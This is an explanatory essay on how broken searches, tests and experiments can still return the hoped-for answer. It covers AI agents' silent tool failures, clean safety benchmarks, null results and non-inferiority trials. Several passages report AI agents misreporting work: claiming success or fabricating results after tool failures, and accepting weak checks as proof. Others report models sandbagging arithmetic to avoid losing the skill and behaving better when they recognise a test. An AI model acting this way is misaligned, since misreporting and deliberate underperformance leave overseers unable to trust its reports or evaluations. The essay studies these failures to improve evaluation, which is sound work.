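# Tasks where a broken solution still produces the answer the requester hoped for

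## What kind of task makes failure look like success?

In some tasks, an attempt that goes wrong still produces the answer the requester hoped for. A security scanner that never started lists no vulnerabilities. An experiment with a bug in it often shows no effect. A botched replication fails to find the published result, which looks like evidence against the original paper. Scientists and software testers met this problem long before AI. It now also arises when people give searches, experiments and tests to AI agents (language models that can write code and run commands) and read only the final report.

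In an invented case, a developer asks an agent whether their billing program can charge a customer twice when the connection drops during a payment. The agent writes forty tests, each of which cuts the connection at a different moment, and saves them in a folder called `tests/payment`. It then writes a script that runs the forty files from a list of their names. The script looks in `tests/payments`, with an extra "s", which does not exist. It skips any file it cannot open, so it skips all forty, prints "0 failed" and exits with a success code. The agent sees the zero and reports "no bug found", and the developer, who has a release to get out, ships the program.

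Nobody in this story has lied, and the report may even be true, if the program never charges anyone twice. But the developer would have read the same three words if all forty tests had run and passed, so the report doesn't show whether they did.

The *hoped-for answer* is the result the requester would welcome, here "no bug found". A *broken run* is an attempt in which the method did not do its job, even if the answer happens to be correct. A *silent failure* is a broken run that shows no error and returns a plausible output. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of tools for AI agents, defines the term in more detail for tool calls: the call appears to succeed, the information returned is insufficient for the task, and nothing adequately discloses the shortfall to the agent or the user. In one example, a database returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records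 and the agent presents them as "the records". A timeout that reaches the user would be a loud failure, and the user would know to try again.

*Sensitivity* is the probability that a working method finds an existing flaw or effect. Forty tests can miss a double charge that happens only at a moment none of them covers, so even a faultless run might have had a sensitivity well below one. How much "no bug found" should change anyone's mind depends on both the sensitivity and the probability that the run worked at all. A *positive control* is a case where the tester knows the flaw or effect is present and runs the method to show that it can detect it. If the agent had first run its script on a copy of the billing program with the double charge deliberately added, the script would have printed "0 failed" there too, and the agent would have had good reason to check the path.

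More ordinary checks would not have helped, because the billing script terminated and printed a number. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, reports that agents increasingly verify that an experiment terminates and produces a metric, but rarely verify the properties that decide whether the experiment could have falsified the hypothesis.

### Four forms

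A *null result* is an experiment's finding of no detectable effect or difference. A team might want to save money by training an image model on compressed pictures, and hope that accuracy will not suffer. If a misspelt setting leaves the compression switched off, the team trains the same model twice on uncompressed pictures. The two accuracies match, so compression appears not to reduce accuracy.

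The search in the billing case gave a *clean result*, a report that a search or test found nothing wrong. A real example comes from the credit-reporting company Equifax. On 9 March 2017, the day after a warning from the US Department of Homeland Security, Equifax scanned its systems for a vulnerable version of Apache Struts, a framework for building web applications, and found none. Attackers got in on 13 March. According to IT World Canada's *Congress report*, a congressional committee later heard that the scan had missed Struts because it ran on a server's root directory and not on the subdirectory that listed Struts.

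A search can also query the right source with the wrong term. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of commercial data services that agents use as tools, describes a job-type filter that accepts "fellowship" and "temporary" but returns zero rows and a success status code for "internship" and "freelance". An agent that searched for freelance work would get zero results regardless of how many freelance jobs there were.

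Someone attempting a refutation hopes to find that another person's claim is false. For example, researchers doubt a published finding that a compound slows the growth of tumour cells, so they repeat the experiment. A technician stores the compound at too high a temperature and it decomposes. The cells grow as usual, and the researchers announce that the finding does not replicate.

Passing checks are tests, proofs and monitors that return "pass". For example, a company wants to be sure that its website turns away every suspended account. Its test tries to log in with each suspended account in a practice database and passes if none gets through. But the database contains no suspended accounts, so the test passes without trying a single login. This is a *vacuous pass*, in which a check passes because the condition it exists to test never arose.

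These forms overlap. The billing case, for example, is a clean search made up of passing checks. In all of them, a fault can produce the hoped-for answer without being biased toward it. Most ways of breaking a scanner leave an empty list, and a random fault will hardly ever make it print a working attack on a flaw that does not exist.

### Showing presence and showing absence

If the agent had found a double charge, it could have given the developer steps to reproduce it, and the developer could have confirmed the bug without trusting the agent, the script or the path. A result of "no bug found" has no steps to reproduce. It is a claim about every moment at which the connection could drop, and the only evidence for it is the quality of the search.

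The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra stressed this difference. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, a report from July 1970, he compared programming to mathematics, where everyone accepts that a single counterexample refutes a conjecture. In *On the reliability of programs*, he calculated how long it would take to test one small component exhaustively. His university's computer multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were 2^54 possible multiplications. At 2^14 multiplications a second, trying them all would take 2^40 seconds, or about 30,000 years. He concluded that testing is very effective at revealing bugs but can never establish that a program has none.

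"Never" is too strong. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if there are finitely many, and that even when there are infinitely many, tests rule out bugs for the inputs they cover. Dijkstra's multiplier also has finitely many inputs, but trying them all would take too long. So a claim of absence can be as good as the coverage behind it. Dijkstra was worried about tests that really ran but covered too little. In a broken run, people are mistaken about the coverage, which in the billing case was zero out of forty.

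Evaluators of AI systems face the same asymmetry. They can confirm that a model has an ability by watching it succeed, but CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of a textbook from a French AI safety centre, notes that they cannot conclusively prove that an ability is missing. OpenAI's GPT-4 at first appeared unable to play the video game Minecraft, partly because of the test set-up. It could play once researchers built suitable scaffolding, which is software that feeds the model information and carries out its commands.

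### Why refutations belong here

Saying that a paper is wrong sounds like a discovery, and sometimes it is one. In 2013 an undergraduate, Yang Yang Hu, tried to replicate a paper on American elections that the statistician Andrew Gelman had co-authored five years earlier, and found that Gelman had got the sign of one variable wrong. Gelman immediately published a correction telling readers to consider everything in the crucial section wrong until proved otherwise, as Nuzzo recounted in *Fooling Ourselves* (*Nature*, 2015). Hu had identified a specific error, so anyone could check it without having to trust Hu's competence.

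Many refutations rest on a null result. Somebody repeats an experiment, the effect does not appear, and they infer that it isn't real. That inference holds only if the attempt could have detected a real effect. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers once worked with a group that had reported that horizontal eye movements help people retrieve memories. Together they tried to replicate the finding and failed. Nuzzo writes that the sceptics stayed sceptical and that a single failed replication did not convince the proponents. Neither side was unreasonable, since one null result is compatible with a missing effect and with an attempt that could not detect it.

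Researchers at the biotechnology firm Amgen reported in 2012 that they could replicate only 6 of 53 landmark studies in cancer and blood research. The 47 failed replications are evidence against the original papers only to the extent that Amgen's own experiments were done correctly, and the count alone doesn't show how many were.

### The answer depends on who is asking

When a broken script reports no bugs, a developer who wants to ship will welcome the result and miss the error. A bug hunter who gets paid per bug will be disappointed by the same result, open the script and find the extra "s".

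People may accept a result they hoped for even when the test could not work. Psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told subjects that a drop of saliva on a test strip would reveal a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some heard that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the first group got the answer they wanted. According to the account quoted in Decision Science News' *When to stop information search?*, the second group waited a lot longer before accepting the result.

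Working scientists show a similar pattern. Nuzzo describes a 2004 study that followed discussions in three leading molecular-biology laboratories as researchers worked through 165 experiments. In 88% of the cases where a result went against expectations, the researchers blamed the way they had run the experiment. They gave little or no scrutiny to results that matched expectations. Blaming the method may often have been right, since laboratory work frequently goes wrong. But methods presumably also go wrong when the result is the expected one, and those errors go uncorrected. Gelman said that coding errors often give ridiculous results, which prompt the analyst to look for the mistake, but that his own error had given results that looked perfectly reasonable.

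The errors that survive should therefore lean towards what researchers hope for, and in psychology they do. A 2011 analysis of more than 250 papers, also in Nuzzo's account, found that over one in ten p-values was wrong (a p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect). Among errors big enough to change whether a result was statistically significant, more than 90% favoured the researchers' expectations. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, checked over 250,000 p-values from eight journals by computer. One paper in eight contained an error large enough that it may have affected the conclusion, and these errors were more common among results reported as significant. This could be because researchers check unwelcome results more carefully or because journals prefer significant results,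 and the counts alone cannot separate the two. Most of these researchers were hoping to find an effect, so the hoped-for answer can be that something is present as well as that it is absent. Physicists guard against uneven checking with blind analysis, which keeps the result hidden until the analysis is final.

What a requester hopes for depends on the purpose of the request, which is hard to guess from a job title. In spring 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received a scan of their code by Claude Mythos, a restricted model from the AI company Anthropic. The scan found one low-severity vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the project had looked forward to the report as a chance to find and fix bugs, though another code owner might have been delighted to see so few. The result is consistent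 with two explanations. Stenberg took it as a sign that the claims for the model were marketing, while others in the industry, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*, credited curl's robust security.

Agents can also be lenient about their own results. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, agents treated limited checks as proof that they had met broader requirements and accepted results as satisfactory despite contradictory evidence. This leniency would let through unwelcome answers as well as hoped-for ones.

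### Neighbouring problems

A false alarm is the opposite error, a report of a flaw that is not there. The Mythos scan of curl listed five findings. heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reports that curl's security team spent a few hours on them and confirmed one as a vulnerability; three were false positives and the last was an ordinary bug. False alarms waste time, but unlike a missed flaw, each one identifies a place somebody can check to settle the matter. Which error is more common depends partly on what people get paid for. Curl ended its cash rewards for bug reports in January 2026 because, the project said, they gave people too strong an incentive "to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" (quoted in Neowin's *Beloved tool, cURL is shutting down its bug bounty over AI slop*).

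An agent is cheating deliberately only if it knows its report is false. An agent that sees forty skipped tests and writes "all tests passed" is cheating, but the agent in the billing case saw "0 failed" and believed it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) gives some evidence that this difference matters in practice. Agents that were told their tool had failed reported the failure honestly, and the fabrication came largely from cases where nothing in the input declared a failure. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest answers by an order of magnitude. That fix changes the information the agent gets, so it would do less to stop an agent that meant to deceive.

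*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies another related failure, "false success", in which an agent says it has finished a task but the state of its environment shows otherwise. If an agent claims to have changed a flight booking, someone can open the booking to check, but "no bug found" leaves no such record, because the billing program is the same whether or not the tests ran.

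A model may also hide an ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. CeSIA cites experiments in which several models, among them Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, deliberately did worse at arithmetic after reading that high scores would lead developers to remove the skill. In such cases, a null result can be wrong even if the test works properly. A positive control on another model would not reveal the sandbagging, because it shows only that the test detects the skill in a model that displays it. Sandbagging and a broken scoring script can also occur in the same test.

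## How much does a clean result tell you if the method may be broken?

A target with a flaw can give a clean result in two ways. Either the method worked and missed the flaw, or the method was broken and would have come back clean whatever was there. Let *s* be the sensitivity of a working run and *b* the probability that a run is silently broken, and suppose that broken runs always come back clean. A real flaw then gives a clean result with probability

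b + (1 − b)(1 − s)

The first term is the chance of a broken run. The second is the chance of a working run, 1 − b, times the chance that it misses the flaw, 1 − s.

For example, a company tests 1,000 programs, and 300 of them have a flaw. One run in five is broken (b = 0.2), a working run finds an existing flaw nine times out of ten (s = 0.9), and there are no false alarms. These figures are invented, but they give the following results on average:

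| | Flawed programs | Sound programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working run, flaw detected | 216 | 0 | 216 |
| Working run, clean result | 24 | 560 | 584 |
| Broken run, clean result | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the 784 clean results, 84 (10.7%) are wrong. Broken runs produced 200 of the clean results (25.5%), including 60 of the 84 wrong ones. Most of these 200 are correct, but only because the program was sound. None of the 216 detections came from a broken run.

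A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Here a flawed program gives a clean result with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and a sound program always does, so the ratio is 0.28. The odds of a flaw start at 300 to 700, or 0.43. Multiplying by 0.28 gives odds of 0.12, which is the same 10.7% probability as before. If no run ever broke, the ratio would be 0.1, and only 30 of 730 clean results (4.1%) would be wrong.

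The share of clean results that are wrong also depends on how common flaws are. If only 50 of the 1,000 programs had a flaw, the same scanner would be wrong in 1.5% of its clean results. So a company whose clean results have nearly always turned out to be right may have a good scanner or just few flawed programs.

### Repeating the run

Someone who distrusts a clean result will probably run the test again. This gives a working method another chance to catch the 24 misses, but it doesn't help with the 60 flawed programs whose run was broken if the break persists, as the misspelt path in the billing script would. A second run lowers the share of clean results that are wrong to 8.2%. Even if the company repeated the test endlessly and found every flaw that a working run can find, 60 of the remaining 760 clean results (7.9%) would be wrong. After k runs the likelihood ratio is b + (1 − b)(1 −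 s)^k, which never falls below b.

If each run broke independently of the others, ten clean results in a row would have a likelihood ratio of 0.28^10, or about three in a million. If any break affected all ten runs, the ratio would be 0.2, and the reports would look the same as in the independent case.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, derived the same formula for a problem in cryptography. Some protocols need large prime numbers, and the Rabin-Miller test rejects a non-prime with probability at least 3/4 in each round. A non-prime therefore survives k rounds with probability at most 4^−k, and 64 rounds bring this down to 2^−128, a common security target. But a stray cosmic ray can flip a bit in the computer's memory, and Gunn and colleagues assume that at least one bit, if flipped, would make the test accept every number. For code that stays in memory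 for a month, they put the probability of such a flip at 2.6 × 10^−13, more than 2^80 times the target. More rounds don't reduce this probability, so they achieve almost nothing after about the 21st. Error-correcting memory does help, because it makes the flip less likely.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies similar reasoning to calculated risks. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is assuming that the calculation is sound. If the answer is one in a billion and the chance of a serious mistake in the argument is one in a thousand, the calculated figure is not much use as an estimate of the actual risk.

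After a certain point, more clean results can make a flaw more likely. Suppose a working scanner raises a false alarm at random on 5% of its runs on sound programs. It would then give fifty clean results in a row on a sound program only about 8% of the time, while a broken scanner would do so every time. Among programs with only clean results, the share with a flaw falls to 8.8% after two runs, then rises to 24.7% after fifty. It eventually returns to the original 30%, because the only scanners still giving nothing but clean results are broken. Gunn and colleagues found the same effect in a model of police line-ups. They assumed even prior odds of guilt, and that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Confidence in the suspect's guilt started to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reached 95%.

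A *planted fault* is a flaw the tester inserts on purpose, as a positive control, to check whether a run is working. Suppose the company plants one in each program, that it is as hard to find as the real flaws, and that whether a working run catches it is independent of whether that run catches the real one. The company then keeps a clean result only if the same run caught the planted fault. This removes all 200 clean results from broken runs and about 58 of the 584 from working runs. About 526 remain, and about 22 of them (4.1%) are wrong, the same share as if no run had broken.

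Repetition also becomes useful again after this check. A second clean result from runs known to work would lower the wrong share to 0.4% if a working method's misses are independent from one run to the next. Misses in repeated scans by the same AI model may not be independent. The planted fault must also be representative of the real ones, and choosing such a fault is a separate problem.

### The rule of three

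So far each test has had a fixed chance of finding a flaw, but often we want to know how rare a bad event is when it has not happened yet. If the event has probability p in each trial, the probability that it never happens in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after n trials without the event, 3/n is an upper 95% confidence bound on its probability, which is known as the *rule of three*.

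The rule is usually credited to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces it in the medical literature back to 1975. In Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example, radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The upper bound is 3/167, or 1.8%, so the new agent's true reaction rate could still be twelve times the old one's. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or complications in their series of operations.

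The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them to ask of any report of zero events how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The rule's n covers only the number of patients. If doctors notice only half of the reactions, the bound doubles to 3.6%. If there is a 20% chance that nobody was recording reactions, the probability of seeing zero events is at least 20% whatever the true rate, so no number of patients can bring it down to 5%. In the billing case, a developer who treated the forty tests as a random sample of dropped connections would calculate a bound of 3/40, or 7.5%, even though the correct n was zero.

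Some statisticians think the rule is too cautious. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that radiologists already know something about contrast agents. Suppose they expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and are 95% sure that its rate is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their 95% upper limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule's figure.

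The paper also shows how a cautious bound can mislead when it is used in a later calculation. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule's upper bound as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% probability that Casey had the disorder, compared with 5.3% using the paper's best estimate of the rate. The paper recommends using everything known to form the estimate, which for a clean result would include how often the method breaks.

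### Clean safety benchmarks

Developers of AI models often test safety with a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts that ask for harmful things, and hope that the model gives no harmful answers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how strongly such a clean result supports the claim that a model is safe. Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* as the most that any single outcome of an evaluation could change the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given the evaluator's testing budget. Zero harmful answers is the best possible benchmark result for showing safety, so the ceiling on evidence of safety is the amount a clean result changes those odds.

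Kaur compares a model that gives harmful answers at some rate with one that gives them at half that rate, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05% and 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, the likelihood ratio for seeing no harmful answers is (0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.77. Someone who started at even odds would lower their probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%. This is weak evidence even if the method worked, because a model with a 0.1% harm rate would produce no harmful answers in 520 prompts 59% of the time.

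Kaur's figures change quickly with the harm rate:

| Harm rate | Chance of a clean sheet on 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 460,514 |

If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds that the model has a given harm rate below about 14 in a million. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is that rare, since the rates for the most catastrophic harms are largely unmeasured. The 2026 paper *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measures rare harms with fewer samples by using importance sampling. It draws answers from a version of the model steered towards harmful output, then weights them to correct for the steering. But a scoring script that marks every answer harmless would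 still produce an estimate of zero.

One of Kaur's results seems to contradict the idea that finding a failure is stronger evidence than finding none. When the harm rate is above a threshold called the *crossing rate*, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. The crossing rate is 0.133% for 520 prompts and is inversely proportional to the number of prompts. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean result shifts the odds by a factor of about 14, and one harmful answer shifts them by a factor of about 7.

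At a rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers, and at half that rate between two and three. A single harmful answer is fewer than either model would be expected to give, so it also favours the safer one. It favours the more dangerous model only if that model's rate is below about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate. This reasoning compares two rates of harm. If the question is instead whether the model can produce the harmful answer at all, one reproducible example settles it, and a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't.

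Kaur then compared the sizes of eight evaluation suites with these requirements. Seven have enough prompts that a model with a 1% harm rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no harmful responses. None has enough prompts to achieve this for a harm rate of 0.1%. Comparing two models is harder than bounding the harm rate of one. An evaluator would need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, and with the eight suites that chance is between 15% and 59%.

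These percentages are calculated from the number of prompts and assumed harm rates; Kaur did not run any models. The smallest suite, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts and measures whether models refuse too often. The largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges that putting the suites on one scale is a simplification, but the contrast between common and rare harms does not depend on it.

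### Testing for an absent capability

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), ask a related question about what models can do. An evaluator chooses a threshold, such as success in 1% of attempts, and assumes that the model succeeds at least that often. The evaluator rejects this assumption only if the model succeeds so rarely that the result would be improbable under it. The test is one-sided because only a low success rate counts as evidence that the capability is absent.

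An evaluator who sees no successes needs 299 independent attempts to rule out a success rate of 1% or more at the usual 5% error rate, which is the rule of three in reverse. Testing many capabilities requires more attempts per capability, because every test is another chance to declare a capability absent by mistake. The simplest correction that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities, so ten capabilities would need 528 attempts each without a success.

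They also give a sequential version, in which the evaluator checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average. When they applied their tests to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability was absent had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the evaluations' policy claims. In those cases a model could exceed the threshold and still have a good chance of passing, though this doesn't show that the models had the capabilities.

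### When the trials are not independent

These sample sizes hold only if the trials are roughly independent, and benchmark prompts often are not. Many tend to be variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With 25 prompts per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

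Asking the same prompt several times raises a similar problem. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found no failures in three samples for 81.7% of its prompt-model combinations, while a few prompts failed all three times. Three samples of one prompt therefore reveal much less than samples of three different prompts. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. The developers sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than answers. In one of the four cases, about half of the sampled answers were bad. Readers can't tell from the card how often users would have received a harmful answer.

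A fault that affects every trial is the extreme case of correlated results. If a broken scoring script marks every answer as harmless, all 520 prompts form a single cluster with a correlation of 1. The design effect is then 520, and the effective sample size is one. Even one overstates the evidence about the model, because the trial tested only the script.

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have studied weaker forms of dependence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found scenarios in which a test record without failures should give less confidence than a record with some. One explanation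 is that if failures come in clusters, a long run without any may be a single lucky stretch, while a few isolated failures show that failures are not clustered.

A second method can help if it does not share the first one's fault. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) modelled a safety system with two kinds of evidence: tests that found no failures, and a formal verification that the software matched its specification. In one plausible example, adding the verification cut the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level. But the tests depended on an oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct, and a mistake in the specification could easily carry over into the oracle. For some starting beliefs, a successful verification even lowered overall confidence. The paper left open whether this happens when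 experts judge real systems.

For AI evaluations, Kaur proposes a positive control, which means reporting how often the procedure succeeds on a model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models suitable for this but almost none report the success rate. The success rate on acceptable models matters too. If a team of human attackers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed attack has a likelihood ratio of 0.11, about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 0.67. A model that recognises the test and behaves better during it would make the positive control look more informative than it is.

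## How did experimental science learn to read a null result?

When a clinical trial finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments, doctors often call it a "negative" trial. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to the word because it implies that the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually the trial has only failed to show one.

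One trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and sclerotherapy, in which a doctor injects the vein to seal it. The researchers reported a calculation suggesting they needed 1,800 patients, but studied only 100. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

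*Power*, the sensitivity of a statistical test, is the probability that a study gives a statistically significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. The octreotide trial had 5% power to detect the difference that its researchers had called worthwhile. A test at the usual 5% significance level also gives a significant result 5% of the time when there is no difference. The trial therefore had a 95% chance of a "not significant" result whether there was a worthwhile difference or none. That result had a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gave no information about whether the worthwhile difference existed.

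Low statistical power was common in clinical trials. Altman and Bland cite Freiman and colleagues' finding that only 30% of 71 "negative" trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 and 1979 were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between the treatments. A similar sample from 1988 was no better. Mistaking such trials for evidence of no effect can delay a useful treatment. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs (mostly streptokinase) after heart attacks found a significant effect, but the combined results showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

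A power calculation assumes that the study is carried out as planned. If a pharmacy had mixed up the labels in the octreotide trial and given both groups the same treatment, the chance of a significant result would still have been 5% with 1,800 patients.

### Testing for equivalence

Researchers who want to claim that two things are the same need a different test. They choose the smallest difference that would matter, then test whether the true difference is smaller. The standard method is called *two one-sided tests*.

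The team that hopes to train its image model on compressed pictures without losing accuracy might decide that a change of less than one percentage point doesn't matter. Suppose it then measures an accuracy 0.2 points lower with compression, and the standard error of this difference (the typical size of its random error) is 0.4 points.

The first test assumes that compression lowers the score by at least one point. The measured difference, −0.2, is 0.8 points away from −1, or 2.0 standard errors. The second test assumes that compression raises the score by at least one point. The measured difference is 1.2 points away from +1, or 3.0 standard errors. Each test rejects its assumption at the 5% level if the distance exceeds 1.645 standard errors. Both distances do, so the team can conclude that the true difference is less than one point in either direction. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval,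 from −0.86 to +0.46, lies entirely between −1 and +1.

Suppose a smaller study also measures −0.2, but with a standard error of 0.8. The distances shrink to 1.0 and 1.5 standard errors, so neither test rejects its assumption, and the team can't claim equivalence. The result of an ordinary significance test would have been "no significant difference" for both studies.

This procedure stops a study from producing the hoped-for answer just because it is small or noisy. It gives much less protection against a misspelt setting that leaves compression off. The true difference would then be zero, and with a standard error of 0.4 points the experiment would show equivalence 61% of the time. If compression really lowered the score by two points, a working experiment would show equivalence less than once in 10,000 attempts.

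### Trials that hope for "no worse"

Drug regulators face this problem whenever a company wants to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. If the old drug prevents death or irreversible harm, giving some patients a placebo is generally unethical, so the company compares the two drugs instead. In a *non-inferiority trial*, which is one half of the equivalence test, the company chooses a margin and tries to show that the new drug is not worse by more than that.

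In July 2000 the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, endorsed E10, a guideline on clinical trials. The US version, the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), defines *assay sensitivity* as a trial's "ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment". Without assay sensitivity, a good drug fails a trial designed to find a difference, but a useless drug can pass a non-inferiority trial, because two treatments also look similar when neither works.

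The margin should prevent this. Under E10, it can't be larger than the smallest advantage over placebo that the old drug would reliably have in such a trial. Suppose the old drug usually cures 70% of patients and a placebo cures 50%, and the old drug's advantage has reliably been at least 12 points. The company chooses a stricter margin of 6 points, so a successful new drug would have to keep at least half of those 12 points.

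The new drug is inert. In a well-run trial with 2,000 patients in each group, about 70% would recover on the old drug and 50% on the new one, so the new drug would fail by a wide margin. But if only one patient in ten takes the tablets, about 52% recover on the old drug and 50% on the new one. The 95% confidence interval for the new drug then runs from about 5 points worse to 1 point better, which excludes 6 points worse, so the inert drug passes. The old drug's 52% recovery rate is a clue, and E10 mentions such visibly atypical results as a sign that a trial may have differed from the earlier ones.

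The guideline lists patients skipping their tablets as one of several causes. Doctors may enrol people who don't have the disease or who would have recovered anyway. Patients may take other medicines that interfere with the drug or leave less room for improvement. An assessor who knows that everyone is getting a potentially active drug may tend to read blood pressures as normal.

The FDA text also describes how these faults affect incentives. A company that hopes to beat a placebo has strong reasons to make sure patients take their tablets, because most mistakes make its drug look worse. A company that hopes to show its drug is no worse than an existing one may have much weaker reasons. It still has good reason to measure precisely, because imprecise measurements widen the confidence interval and make it harder to exclude the margin. And if it believes its drug is better than the old one,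 it has a reason to run the whole trial well.

Without a placebo group, reviewers have to infer assay sensitivity from whether similar past trials regularly distinguished effective drugs from ineffective ones, and whether this trial was run well. For many infections, the history is clear because treated patients recover far more often than untreated ones. For depression, anxiety, angina and seasonal allergies, effective drugs often fail to beat placebo in well-controlled trials. E10 says a finding of non-inferiority is not informative about efficacy when the history can't support the margin.

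A *three-arm trial* gives some patients the new drug, some the old drug and some a placebo. The old drug then serves as a positive control inside the trial:

| Old drug beats placebo | New drug beats placebo | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The new drug works |
| Yes | No | The trial could detect an effective drug, which is evidence against the new one |
| No | No | The trial can't show whether the new drug works |
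| No | Yes | The new drug works, and the difference itself shows assay sensitivity |

The second and third rows would look the same in a two-arm trial against placebo, and the first and third would look the same in a two-arm trial against the old drug.

The same reasoning applies to safety. If a company wants to show that its drug does not cause a side effect, E10 says the trial should ordinarily include another drug that does cause it. Otherwise, nobody knows whether the trial would have detected the side effect.

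EFSPI (2024), a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, criticises the E10 guideline for favouring placebo groups. It points out that most areas of medicine now have effective treatments, which makes placebo trials increasingly hard to run. The guideline offers compromises, such as a short placebo period at the start or moving patients to an effective treatment as soon as they get worse, but EFSPI does not think these designs solve the ethical problem. When a trial cannot include a placebo group, the case for assay sensitivity depends on earlier trials and on how well the company ran the new one.

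Freiman's figures come from trials that failed to find a difference, and they measure only whether those trials had enough patients. They therefore don't show how often non-inferiority trials lack assay sensitivity.

### Checking welcome results as hard as unwelcome ones

Like the molecular biologists who gave little scrutiny to expected results, physicists have tended to stop checking once a measurement agrees with the accepted value. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes the usual routine, in which physicists compare a result with accepted theory and earlier experiments and, if it disagrees, look for bugs and fix them until the agreement is acceptable.

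*Blind analysis* hides the answer until the analysts have finished checking their work. For example, a program could add a secret 0.7 to a measured value of 2.1. The physicists would see 2.8 and could not tell whether the real result agreed with an accepted value of 2.0. They would have to look for bugs until they believed the analysis was right.

Analysts still need to see enough to find their mistakes. *Measurement of Ω_m, Ω_Λ from a blind analysis of Type Ia supernovae* used the brightness of exploding stars to estimate how much matter and dark energy the universe contains. The analysis program fitted the original data but never printed the result. It then altered the brightnesses and fitted them again, so that the researchers could examine diagnostics without seeing the real answer.

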